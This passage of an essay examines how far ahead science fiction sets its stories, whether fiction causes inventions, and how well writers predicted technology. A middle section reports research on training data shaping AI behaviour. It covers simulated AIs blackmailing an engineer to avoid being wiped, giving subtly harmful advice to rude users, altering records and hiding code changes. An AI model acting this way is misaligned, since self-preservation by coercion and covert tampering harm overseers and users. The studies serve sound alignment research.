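Franchises repeat the same dates, so Wythoff and Leane reduced the more than 800 episodes of *Star Trek* to 12 series and 13 films. They kept about 100 *Doctor Who* entries because the dates vary so much. These entries have a large effect on the results for the most distant settings. An earlier draft by Wythoff and Leane lists the 100 works with the latest settings, and 28 of them are *Doctor Who* stories. *Dune* and *The Time Machine* appear three times each, once as a novel and twice as a film.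 Seven of the 100 works date from before 1945, which is close to the 6 per cent share of such works in the whole dataset. Without *Doctor Who*, they make up seven of 72, or nearly 10 per cent. A researcher could therefore report that older writers were no more drawn to the very far future than recent ones, or somewhat more drawn to it, depending on how they count *Doctor Who*.

### Whether the future has moved closer

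Wythoff and Leane ask whether writers in the 1950s looked further ahead than writers in the 2010s, but leave the answer to other researchers. In *Measuring Futurity; the Future of Modeling; and the Risks of Synthetic Data* (2026), a later conference talk from the Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton, the dataset's curator questions placing every story on one timeline and favours more fluid scales, such as a clock that runs at the pace of melting glaciers.

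An analysis by decade would need to treat each medium separately, because a change in the mix of media could look like a change in how far ahead writers set their stories. Suppose that half of all novels and 80 per cent of all films are always set within 50 years. If films grow from a tenth of the sample to seven-tenths, the near-future share rises from 53 to 71 per cent, even though neither medium has changed. Film has in fact grown. Follows, in *What is the most popular time period for movies?*, puts two-thirds of all films in the present century.

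The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024) avoids part of this problem by leaving out books. It uses the language model GPT-4o to classify the 200 science fiction films and television shows from each decade since the 1950s with the most user votes on IMDb. Few of the 1950s stories take place in the future. The share set in the future has risen steadily since, usually in the near future and often after something has gone badly wrong. Because each decade contributes the same number of works, the growth of the industry cannot explain the rise. But the votes come from today's viewers, who may remember only certain kinds of old film, and the study does not record how many years ahead the stories are set. A survey of Wikipedia's film categories by penguinsfly also finds a rise in future settings, though past settings rose faster.

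The Pudding's result shows why the share of science fiction films set in the future should be distinguished from how far ahead those films are set. The share could rise while the typical number of years ahead stays the same.

Some evidence suggests that the typical distance has been stable. Current Affairs' *The Dystopias of Yesterday* (2024) puts it at about 40 years for the classic dystopias. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is set 35 years after its publication, and Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451* (1953) about 40 years after. The article also counts Harry Harrison's *Make Room! Make Room!* (1966) as a 40-year case, but its 1990s setting is at most 33 years ahead. Some six decades after Orwell's novel, the novelist Karl Schroeder told io9 (*Why Science Fiction Likes To Look 50 Years Into The Future*) that many writers still gravitate to a "sweet spot" 30 to 80 years ahead. A story set any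 closer may be irrelevant before it comes out, and one set much further ahead gives readers nothing to care about.

Writers' preference for round dates could also produce a trend. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) and Upton Sinclair's *The Millennium* (1924) are both set in 2000, and a 1921 poster gives the same year for Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.*, whose text has no date. A story set in 2000 belongs to io9's middle future if it came out in 1949 and to the near future if it came out in 1950. If enough writers kept using 2000, the near-future share would have risen after the 1940s, as it did. Kevin Kelly's *The Missing Near Future*, published on The Technium, recounts a similar experience that the computer scientist Danny Hillis described to him. In Hillis's childhood the future meant the year 2000, and that date stayed fixed, so the future shrank by a year every year. After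 2000 writers needed a new date, which might help explain the jump to the far future that io9 found. This is only a hypothesis, but it could be tested with Wythoff and Leane's data.

Wythoff and Leane's sample includes only stories set in the future, which creates a different bias that hides any shrinkage that has occurred. Their rules exclude William Gibson's *Pattern Recognition*, published in 2003 and set in 2002, though Gibson made his name with near-future novels such as *Neuromancer*. If rapid change leads writers to turn to the present, the past or fantasy, their later books drop out of the sample, and the average distance of the remaining books could even rise. In *Strange Horizons* (2001), Judith Berman examined 86 stories from 13 issues of *Asimov's*, a leading science fiction magazine. A third took place in the past or dwelt on it entirely, and only about a quarter had what Berman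 considered a real future, one that engaged with current concerns. Berman had no earlier count for comparison, so this isn't evidence of a decline, but it shows how much a sample of future settings can miss.

### Expecting change sooner, or losing interest

The economist Robin Hanson analysed the io9 figures in *Closer Horizons*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He warns against reading anything into the ups and downs between decades but finds a long-term fall in the share of far-future stories, significant at the 2 per cent level. If there were no underlying trend, chance would produce an apparent trend this strong about once in fifty samples. The change in the near-future share is significant at the 5 per cent level.

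Hanson offers two explanations. People may expect faster change, so writers can set an equally strange world nearer to the present. Hanson thinks this accounts for some of the trend, but gives more weight to a loss of interest in the distant future. Early in the industrial revolution, people knew they were living through a great transition from farming to industry and wondered where it would lead. Now that industrial life is familiar, they think less about what might replace it.

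Several readers disagreed in the comments on Overcoming Bias. One argued that a writer might avoid the distant future for the opposite reason, because anyone who expects change as rapid as the inventor Ray Kurzweil does will find nothing recognisable 200 years from now to build a story on. The reply was that such beliefs are only a few decades old, whereas the trend covers 130 years. Another reader raised the problem of recent films and television. A third thought the data looked like random noise when divided at 50 years, which is a fair description because the result is on the edge of significance.

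One could separate Hanson's explanations by following a single invention, such as the humanlike machine. If writers expect change sooner, they should set its arrival closer to their own time. If they have merely lost interest in remote eras, that distance should stay about the same, while stories about stranger things become rarer. Čapek's robots are 80 years ahead, if the poster is right. Isaac Asimov's robot story "Robbie" (1939) was originally set 43 years ahead, and Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) 24 years ahead. The film *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with an AI, takes place in about 2025, 12 years ahead. These four fit the first explanation, but it is easy to pick examples that do. *Bicentennial Man* (1999), a robot film whose story spans two centuries, has a median distance of 49 years and does not fit the pattern. A proper test would need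 hundreds of cases. The HSE database already lists products by book and could supply many of them if someone added the setting dates.

### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the best-known argument that the future had become harder to write about. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he predicted that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than humans. These minds would design still better ones, faster and faster. He called this event the Singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point.

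According to Vinge, writers of hard science fiction, which takes the science most seriously, felt the effect first. They could once set their grandest ideas millions of years ahead. Now, when they extrapolated carefully, they ran into "an opaque wall across the future" not far ahead. Even an empire spanning the planets of one solar system seemed to belong to an age after humans. Vinge's Law makes a related claim about characters, but the wall concerns whole societies, because a writer who cannot portray the minds in charge also cannot work out what their world would be like.

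The argument doesn't quite predict that settings will move closer, because a writer can set a story either before the wall or beyond it. Greg Egan's *Schild's Ladder* (2001) takes place 20,000 years from now, when humans have been extinct for nearly 19,000 years. Hollinger's *Stories about the Future* (2006) groups Egan with Charles Stross, Cory Doctorow and others who write about life after the Singularity. The far-future stories that io9 found in the 2000s were often of this kind, so belief in the wall may have pushed some settings further away. The Long Now Foundation's post *the shrinking literary future* gives the opposite impression. It notes that Vinge went from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, set more than 50,000 years ahead, to *Rainbows End*, set in 2025, and that Gibson and Neal Stephenson had also moved towards the present. But these are three of its author's favourite writers, and a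 different three might show the reverse.

Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave this range because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000. Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said hardware progress might begin to level off in the early 2000s if the Singularity was not going to happen.

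The thirty years ended in 2023 without such a mind, but the wider range has four years left. As of December 2026, AI systems surpass the best humans at some intellectual work, including parts of mathematics, but not at nearly all intellectual work. Vinge did not say how broad the machine's abilities had to be, so people could agree on what the machines can do and still disagree about whether the forecast has come true.

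Science fiction writers' difficulty imagining the more distant future is weak evidence for Vinge's forecast, whether or not the forecast comes true by 2030. Vinge treated this difficulty as an early symptom of the Singularity, which would spread to other creative fields as machines took over higher-level jobs. But writers would have the same difficulty if they merely believed that superhuman minds were coming, and many of them had read Vinge.

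### What writers say about the near future

Hollinger quotes Gibson as saying of this change, "It was like the windshield kept getting closer and closer." In Gibson's novel *Pattern Recognition*, a businessman says that people no longer have a future in the way their grandparents did, because the present is too volatile. In a 2020 BBC interview, reported by Spicer (2020), Gibson observed that people had invoked the twenty-first century throughout the twentieth but hardly ever mention the twenty-second.

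Yet Gibson has also said, in a passage Kelly quotes, that the present was always stranger than any future he could invent, and that his craft was to put pieces of it into worlds he only presented as the future. On that account, his move to present-day settings was more a change of label than a loss of foresight. Hollinger adds that science fiction writers have never found it easy to keep ahead of technology. In the 1930s, H. G. Wells was already predicting that later generations would marvel at how ignorant futuristic stories were.

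Kelly instead places the gap in the near future. In Kelly's view, audiences still enjoy distant futures because a story set far enough ahead need not explain how humanity got there. Near settings are the most common in The Pudding's data, but Kelly means futures that are both plausible and desirable, which would exclude the dystopias in that sample. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also describes realistic near-future fiction as scarce and attributes this to readers' fear, since the next few decades look more frightening the faster technology changes.

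More recent complaints are about speed. The novelist S. Andrew Swann, whose first six books were science fiction, now writes fantasy. Swann explains that a novel takes so long to write that technology or events will probably overtake it before it is finished, and prefers to write contemporary fantasy set explicitly in 2025. Swann's last science fiction appeared more than ten years ago, so generative AI cannot have caused the switch. In *gazumped again*, the self-published novelist jamiedibs complains that a novel about mass drone terrorism and AIs running amok was out of date by the time it came out, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The author concluded that it is dangerous to write only one step ahead. According to an article in Kirkus Reviews, writers now know how AI actually began, and may envy Jules Verne, who could speculate without having to work around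 the real technology.

These accounts are sincere, but writers whose near-future novels went smoothly have little reason to post about it. The accounts also describe a timing problem. If a book takes three years to write and publish, a story set five years ahead is only two years ahead when it reaches readers, while one set 50 years ahead is still 47 years ahead. This delay has always existed, but it causes more trouble when the technology in the story changes noticeably within three years, as AI does.

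### From setting distance to fiction's lead

Setting a story closer to the present does not imply that the real technology will follow the story sooner. For the twelve technologies in the earlier table, the mean lag was about 44 years. If that lag held, a story set 100 years ahead would date the technology 56 years too late, and one set 12 years ahead would date it 32 years too early.

The date in a story is sometimes not an estimate. *The Reign of King George VI*, published anonymously in 1763, is set between 1900 and 1925, but the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction regards the future in such early works as only a generalised imaginary space, which the date keeps at a distance. Modern dates can be just as loose. A 1997 edition of Bradbury's *The Martian Chronicles* moved its events about three decades later, and later editions of Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* replaced 1992 with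 2021. The publishers changed the dates to keep the stories in the future, not because anyone had made a new estimate of when people would settle Mars or build androids.

How far ahead a story is set is better evidence of how soon writers and readers can imagine a technology arriving, if the stories compared are about the same technology. It also determines when anyone can check the story against reality. *Alien* takes place in 2122 and *Forbidden Planet* in 2220, so nobody reading BFI's *10 great films set in the next 25 years* will live to learn for certain whether they were wrong. *Her*, released in 2013 and set in 2025, could be checked within 12 years. In *The (cinematic) future is upon us*, Bump judges that it came unusually close to the real 2025 and suspects that being set so soon helped. Its makers already had voice assistants on their phones by 2013, and had much less to guess than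 Čapek did.

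## Whether fiction causes the technology it describes

In *Back to the Future Part II*, a 1989 film set partly in 2015, the hero wears self-lacing shoes. Stephens recounts in *How science fiction influenced science fact* that Nike produced a limited run of them in 2016, modelled on the pair in the film, to raise money to fight Parkinson's disease. The film's date was only a year too early, whereas Gernsback's date for radar was 725 years too late. But because Nike was copying the film, the close match is almost no evidence that the screenwriters foresaw anything. It shows that people at Nike liked the idea and could build it by 2016.

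If builders work from stories in this way, the lag will be short for inventions they want and can afford, and long or endless for the rest. A run of short lags would then reflect the builders' tastes more than the writers' foresight. It is also harder to show that a story caused an invention than that the story came first. The causal claim implies that without the story the invention would have come later, in another form, or not at all, and historians can't observe a world in which nobody wrote the story.

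### The Gernsback hypothesis

Hugo Gernsback was a writer, editor and inventor who held dozens of patents, many of them for radio and telephone parts. In 1926 he founded *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine devoted entirely to science fiction, and he argued that its stories worked much like patents. A patent gives an inventor about twenty years of exclusive rights in return for explaining the invention well enough for others in the field to make it. Gernsback thought a story could teach in the same way. Its author might have no idea how to build the device, but a professional inventor would read about it, be inspired and work out the rest.

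At the World Science Fiction Convention in 1952, Hugo Gernsback proposed giving science fiction authors provisional patents, which they could convert into real ones if their inventions became workable within a few decades. The proposal, which was never adopted, would have let writers demand payment from the people who did the experiments. Legal scholars have since tested the claim behind it, which they call the Gernsback hypothesis, against the patent record. For the hypothesis to hold for a given invention, the story must have contained something useful, the inventor must have absorbed it, and it must have helped bring about the invention.

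The easiest way to look for influence is to match patents to earlier stories, as Technovelgy does with news reports. John Jacob Astor's novel *A Journey in Other Worlds* (1894) describes trains that huge magnets pull and push along the track, and Alfred Zehden obtained a US patent for a magnetic railway in 1905. Characters in Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) wear contact lenses that display information, and two inventors patented a similar lens in 2018. There are many such pairs, but they show only that the story came first. Engineers were experimenting with electric railways throughout Astor's time, so Zehden probably didn't need the novel to come up with his design.

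Radar, Gernsback's own favourite example, shows that fiction can anticipate a technology without causing it. Gernsback described radar in 1911, six years before Watson-Watt filed the first of his relevant patents. The dates fit the hypothesis that fiction causes technology, but Watson-Watt had not read the story. Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer who admired Gernsback's book, told him in a 1944 letter that probably none of the researchers who worked on such radio waves in the 1930s had read it either.

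Chronology can also miss real influence, because an idea may change so much before it is patented that its source is unrecognisable. Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992) introduced the word "Metaverse" for a shared virtual world. A New York University patent for controlling animated characters, filed in 1997, uses the word and cites the novel, but it covers technical tools that Stephenson never described. Without that reference, a researcher comparing the two texts would have had little reason to connect them.

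### Science fiction inside patents

A more direct method is to search for patents that formally cite a story. To be patented, an invention must be new and not obvious compared with the "prior art", which is everything already available to the public, including novels and films. When Charles Hall applied to patent a waterbed, the examiner rejected the application because Robert Heinlein had described a "hydraulic bed" in *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961). Hall obtained a patent only after adding technical details that the novel lacked. In its patent disputes with Apple in the 2010s, Samsung argued that the tablets in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* anticipated the design of the iPad.

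Neither case shows that the inventor got the idea from the story, since an examiner put Heinlein in Hall's file and a rival's lawyers brought up *2001*. Citations can therefore exaggerate fiction's influence, but they mostly understate it because the rules discourage citing fiction. A story can prove by itself that an invention isn't new only if it contains enough detail for a skilled person to make the invention, and few stories do. Applicants have to disclose earlier work that might defeat their claim, but they needn't disclose what inspired them, or cite a novel if a technical article covers the same ground. Examiners spend about eighteen hours on an application and have little time to read novels. Until 2000, rejected applications also stayed secret, so any that failed because of a story are missing from the record.

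Inventors and their lawyers also mention fiction more casually, in the body of the patent. A search of Google Patents found Isaac Asimov's name 75 times. Some of these patents cite his work to explain a term such as "cyborg" or to support the idea of ion engines for spacecraft. Dozens of patents on robotics and AI refer to his Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. One inventor renamed a database "AC" after the computer in an Asimov story. A Google patent on web search mentions Asimov and one of his novels only as examples of an author and a book.

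More than 3,000 patent documents mention *Star Trek*, but they are a small share of the total. US patent numbers alone had passed ten million by 2018, so *Star Trek* appears in at most about three of every ten thousand documents, and Asimov in fewer than one in a hundred thousand. These shares overstate fiction's influence in one respect, since lawyers draft most patents and may add a familiar film to make a document clearer, but understate it in another, because inventors have no duty to mention a novel that inspired them.

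Some inventors have said that fiction influenced them. The American engineer Simon Lake called Jules Verne "the director-general of my life" and set out to improve on the *Nautilus*, the submarine in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*. Lake's patent of 1900 describes ballast tanks that work much as Verne's do. This is strong evidence that Verne influenced Lake, but it doesn't establish how much Verne mattered to the technology. Robert Fulton had tested a real submarine, also called *Nautilus*, in 1800, and somebody would very likely have built a vessel like Lake's without Verne.

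Testimony can also be wrong. Martin Cooper, who patented an early mobile phone, was widely said to have got the idea from the communicators in *Star Trek*. In 2015 Cooper said the story was exaggerated and that he had gone along with something he didn't believe. He instead credited the wrist radio in the older comic strip *Dick Tracy*, which lengthens the lag.

The patent evidence supports a weak form of the hypothesis. Fiction has motivated some inventors and occasionally given them a specific problem to work on. There is no sign that stories supply the technical information behind progress on a broad scale, as Gernsback believed they could.

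### Szilard, Wells and the chain reaction

The atomic bomb is the most famous case in which fiction may have influenced the technology it described. H. G. Wells described such a weapon in *The World Set Free* (1914), and the physicist Leo Szilard read the novel shortly before leaving Berlin in 1933. By his own account, it did not occur to him then that the prediction might come true. That autumn in London, he was thinking about a remark by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, that anyone who talked of releasing atomic energy on a large scale was talking moonshine. On a walk, Szilard saw how it might be done. If a neutron could split an atom of some element and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself.

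Wells supplied neither the neutron, which physicists discovered in 1932, nor the mechanism. Rutherford's scepticism seems to have been the immediate provocation. The novel had a clearer effect on what Szilard did next. He patented the chain reaction but wanted to keep the patent secret. In a passage published in 1968 and reproduced in BestRef's *The World Set Free (Spanish Wikipedia)*, he explained that he understood what it would mean "because I had read H.G. Wells". According to Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, excerpted in Powell's *Chapter 1 Moonshine*, Szilard had also read Wells's political tract *The Open Conspiracy* in 1928 and knew Wells personally.

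Szilard was recalling these events decades later, so hindsight may have influenced his account. Even if it is accurate, the chain reaction probably wouldn't have come much later without Wells. Szilard recalls in *Reminiscences* that while he was ill in early 1939, Enrico Fermi thought of the same possibility and discussed it at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard had nearly abandoned his patent by then, and on 26 January he sent a telegram to reinstate it.

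If this is right, Wells changed how one scientist handled a discovery that others were about to make anyway. That may have mattered a great deal for secrecy and politics, but it would have made little difference to the 31-year lag between the novel and the first atomic explosion.

### Computer scientists and their reading

In computing, there is evidence about a whole profession. Jordan (2019), in *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, searched the full text of a large engineering library, IEEE Xplore, for the phrase "science fiction" and kept 1,647 computer science publications. Jordan then coded a random sample of 500 on ten variables, such as where the reference appeared and which works it named. Two variables, the type of paper and the purpose of the reference, required interpretation, so a second person also judged 125 of the papers to check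 agreement.

References to science fiction were a small niche in the field. They appeared mainly in opinion pieces, most often to add inspiration or a sense of innovation, but over time they spread to more types of research. Films came up more often than books. Most of the names were well-known Western ones from the twentieth century, including Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke, William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, *Star Trek*, *Star Wars*, and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*.

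An opinion piece that opens with HAL may be better evidence of how computer scientists address one another than of how they choose their projects. The search also misses papers that mention HAL or Asimov without using the phrase "science fiction". Because every paper in the sample contains the phrase, Jordan can't compare researchers who draw on fiction with those who don't.

Interviews give more direct evidence of motive. For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard asked twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They identified six areas in which literature plays a role: the focus of research, career choice, community formation, communication with the public, ethical thinking, and imagining how technology and society might develop together. Only the first two bear directly on what gets built. This was a small pilot study, so it shows which kinds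 of influence exist but not how common they are. The reading that influences researchers need not be science fiction. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to argue that literature in general was important to his life and work.

Fiction could affect technology more by influencing career choices than by supplying any single idea. If novels about robots draw talented people into AI, the whole field may advance sooner, including the parts that no novelist thought of. Comparing stories with inventions would not reveal this effect. The effect would also be weak evidence that the novels were good forecasts, since the people drawn into the field might build something quite different.

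### Machines that learn from stories about machines

Fiction can affect a language model without inspiring an engineer. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes a lot of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites analyses that found a heavy preponderance of fiction in the training data of open models such as Meta's LLaMA, and describes a common belief among engineers that fiction is rich enough to cover all kinds of social situations. In post-training, the developer then teaches the model to act as a helpful assistant.

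Some of that text is about AI. If most of the AIs in it lie, seize power or resist being switched off, a model playing the role of an AI may predict that AIs behave this way, and act accordingly. Researchers call an AI misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions, and they call this possible cause self-fulfilling misalignment. It complicates the use of fiction in forecasting, because a story about a treacherous AI could come partly true through models being trained on it, even if the author had poor reasons to expect treachery.

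This idea can be tested by experiment, unlike Wells's influence on Szilard in 1933, because researchers can train the same model with and without the stories. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. This is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI by replacing about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. The remaining two received the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

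The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Some scenarios matched the synthetic documents, while others came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows the same models after post-training, when the researchers also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

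| Text about AI in training | Matching scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Matching scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect than documents about bad behaviour. The bad documents raised the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent, but a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so the rise could mean that the model became less decided. The rise did not carry over to the textbook scenarios, and after post-training the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. But when the researchers added the bad documents only at the very end of pretraining, the misaligned share reached 73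 per cent, and it was still 43 per cent after post-training.

The table's results can't be attributed to science fiction alone. The synthetic documents included film plots and passages of science fiction, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, and the filter that removed HAL also removed technical writing about AI safety. Tice and colleagues tested fiction alone with two sets of stories: classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a friendly AI companion added, and nearly 29,000 generated stories about a virtuous entity. Both sets helped much less than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that long stories are mostly plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to generalize from a gentle adventure to a high-stakes decision.

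### Anthropic's stories about good AIs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got better results from fiction. In 2025 it had found that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in a simulated office. In one scenario, an AI learns from company emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did not prepare it for such situations, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

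They think these expectations most likely came from science fiction, and tried to change them with more fiction. They generated stories, none with a blackmail plot, in which an AI follows the company's written principles for Claude. About 14 million tokens of these stories (a token is a word or part of one) significantly reduced misbehaviour. In another experiment, they added about 12,000 stories, many about handling difficult conversations calmly, to a set of documents about the principles, which cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. With a larger set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

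These experiments show that some stories can improve a model, but not that others caused the problem, because nobody retrained Claude without science fiction. Stories also weren't the most efficient remedy. Only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as some 85 million tokens of examples closely modelled on the test. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

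### How far the effect reaches

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in an attempt to repeat the work of Tice and colleagues on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial models from 2025. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but received no safety training, which might have obscured the difference between them.

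On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. In more realistic conversations, both sets of documents tended to help, and on one benchmark the documents about bad AIs helped more. When the models had to carry out tasks as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading either set of documents may make AI misbehaviour more salient to a model, so that it learns good conduct more readily later. If so, novels that warn about AI might improve the behaviour of models trained on them.

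Later training can also overwhelm what a model has read. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used invented rule books, not stories. Models read 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning merchant ships fairly, and were then trained on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the training decisions, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The model could still recite the charter and still endorsed it in conversation.

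This fits reasonably well with *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Those documents seem to matter most where later training doesn't settle how a model should behave. The blackmail scenario was such a case for Claude, because its safety training had hardly covered work with tools. As developers cover more situations directly, old stories should influence models' behavior in fewer of them.

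One recent result suggests that fiction can influence an AI's behaviour even when it depicts no AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of the stories (1.7 per cent), a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with a rude user.

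The researchers also gave different characters different habits to see which ones the model would copy. In one comparison, another model picked up a helpful character's habit about 50 per cent of the time and a dismissive character's about 10 per cent. A sinister robot may therefore influence an assistant less than a polite human adviser with a grudge, who would remain in the training data even if stories about AI were removed. But the experiment's stories were written for the purpose and concentrated at the end of training. A novel among billions of other documents may have a far smaller effect.

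### What the laboratories do about it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests filtering "AI doom" material out of training data or otherwise suppressing its effect. But a model ignorant of how AI might go wrong would be less useful for research on preventing it, so the paper suggests training a separate version for that research, under tighter security. The results of Tice and colleagues favour adding good examples over removing bad ones, and Anthropic has chosen to add good examples.

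The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test and others like it. The improvement cannot all be attributed to fiction, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios closely resembling the test, and later models received several kinds of improved safety training at once. In further simulations, Anthropic has still found AI agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript.

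If laboratories keep choosing what their models are trained on about AI, any link between published science fiction and the behaviour of future machines will depend on those choices. A laboratory might include a novel about a treacherous computer in the training data, leave it out, or include it alongside thousands of synthetic stories about computers that behave well. Outsiders seldom know which, so they can't tell how much the novel influenced a model's behaviour.

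## How science fiction writers and futurists scored when they made predictions

Fiction can influence what engineers build and how language models behave, so a story that comes true is doubtful evidence of its author's foresight. But many science fiction writers also tried to predict the real future in essays and interviews. A collection of these predictions includes successes as well as failures, which lists of famous inventions leave out.

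### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) to answer a common objection to long-range forecasts about AI, that people have never been good at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky, then co-leader of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Because they became famous for entertaining readers, choosing them should avoid the bias of studying only people who became famous for being right. Some of that bias may remain, since readers might have stopped reading a writer whose predictions had come to look silly.

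The team gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. They searched the files for predictions by pattern-matching and by hand, dropped those unrelated to technology, and hired contractors to help with the scoring. This took about eight weeks. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) describes the results as not great, but not terrible.

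None of the predictions came from a novel or short story, so the study tests the writers rather than their fiction. A partial exception is Clarke's book *July 20, 2019* (1986), which includes invented scenes. In one, a character named Halley Archer begins "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, at age 92. Another passage mentions teenagers in stolen "stratocruisers", apparently flying cars. Arb scored both as failed predictions.

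### How the scoring worked

The scorers gave each prediction 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. They also rated its difficulty by guessing how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of the time.

| Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Already generally known |
| 2 | Expert consensus |
| 3 | Speculative but on trend |
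| 4 | Above trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

Arb's spreadsheet combines these ratings into a single score:

score = (correctness ÷ 2) × (difficulty ÷ 5) × weight × log₁₀(years ahead)

The weight is 1 for a claim purely about technology, 0.66 for one about technology and the economy, and 0.33 for one about technology and culture. In 1986 Clarke predicted that robots would do heavy construction work by 2019. The scorers judged this correct and rated its difficulty 3, so it scored 1 × 0.6 × 1 × 1.52, or 0.91.

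Wrong predictions received an embarrassment score, which was higher for easy predictions and for short periods:

embarrassment = ½ × (1 ÷ difficulty + 1 ÷ log₁₀(years ahead))

The antideath therapy, with a difficulty of 1, scored 0.83. Any ratio of impressive to embarrassing predictions depends on how the scorers set the thresholds, and they readily called predictions impressive. Clarke's robot inspectors for nuclear power plants counted as impressive with a difficulty of only 2. A microphone that can tell a cough from a voice, with a difficulty of 3, counted as very impressive, but a wrong prediction with the same difficulty and time horizon did not count as embarrassing.

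### The results

Karnofsky used only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and he excluded ambiguous predictions and near misses when calculating accuracy. The table shows the counts for technology, with the accuracy under this rule and under a stricter one that counts both groups as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Accuracy, ambiguous left out | Accuracy, ambiguous counted as wrong |
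|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |

Asimov's lead over Clarke shrinks from 22 percentage points to 5 when the rule changes. The lead also rests on very few cases. If we treat Asimov's 15 clear results as independent, they are compatible with a true rate between about 45 and 92 per cent.

Some predictions were strikingly accurate. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars", and that people would use the screens of their phones for "reading passages from books". But he also expected ground vehicles to travel "a foot or two off the ground", and Clarke wrongly predicted that "in 2019, everyday passengers will sail along at Mach 2".

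Heinlein did worst, especially on the hardest predictions (difficulty 4 or 5). Of those with clear results, he got only 1 of 17 right, compared with 10 of 21 for Asimov and 14 of 24 for Clarke. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe, such as that nobody would travel through time. He said in one place that people would probably still be seeking a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

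### Judgments that could have gone the other way

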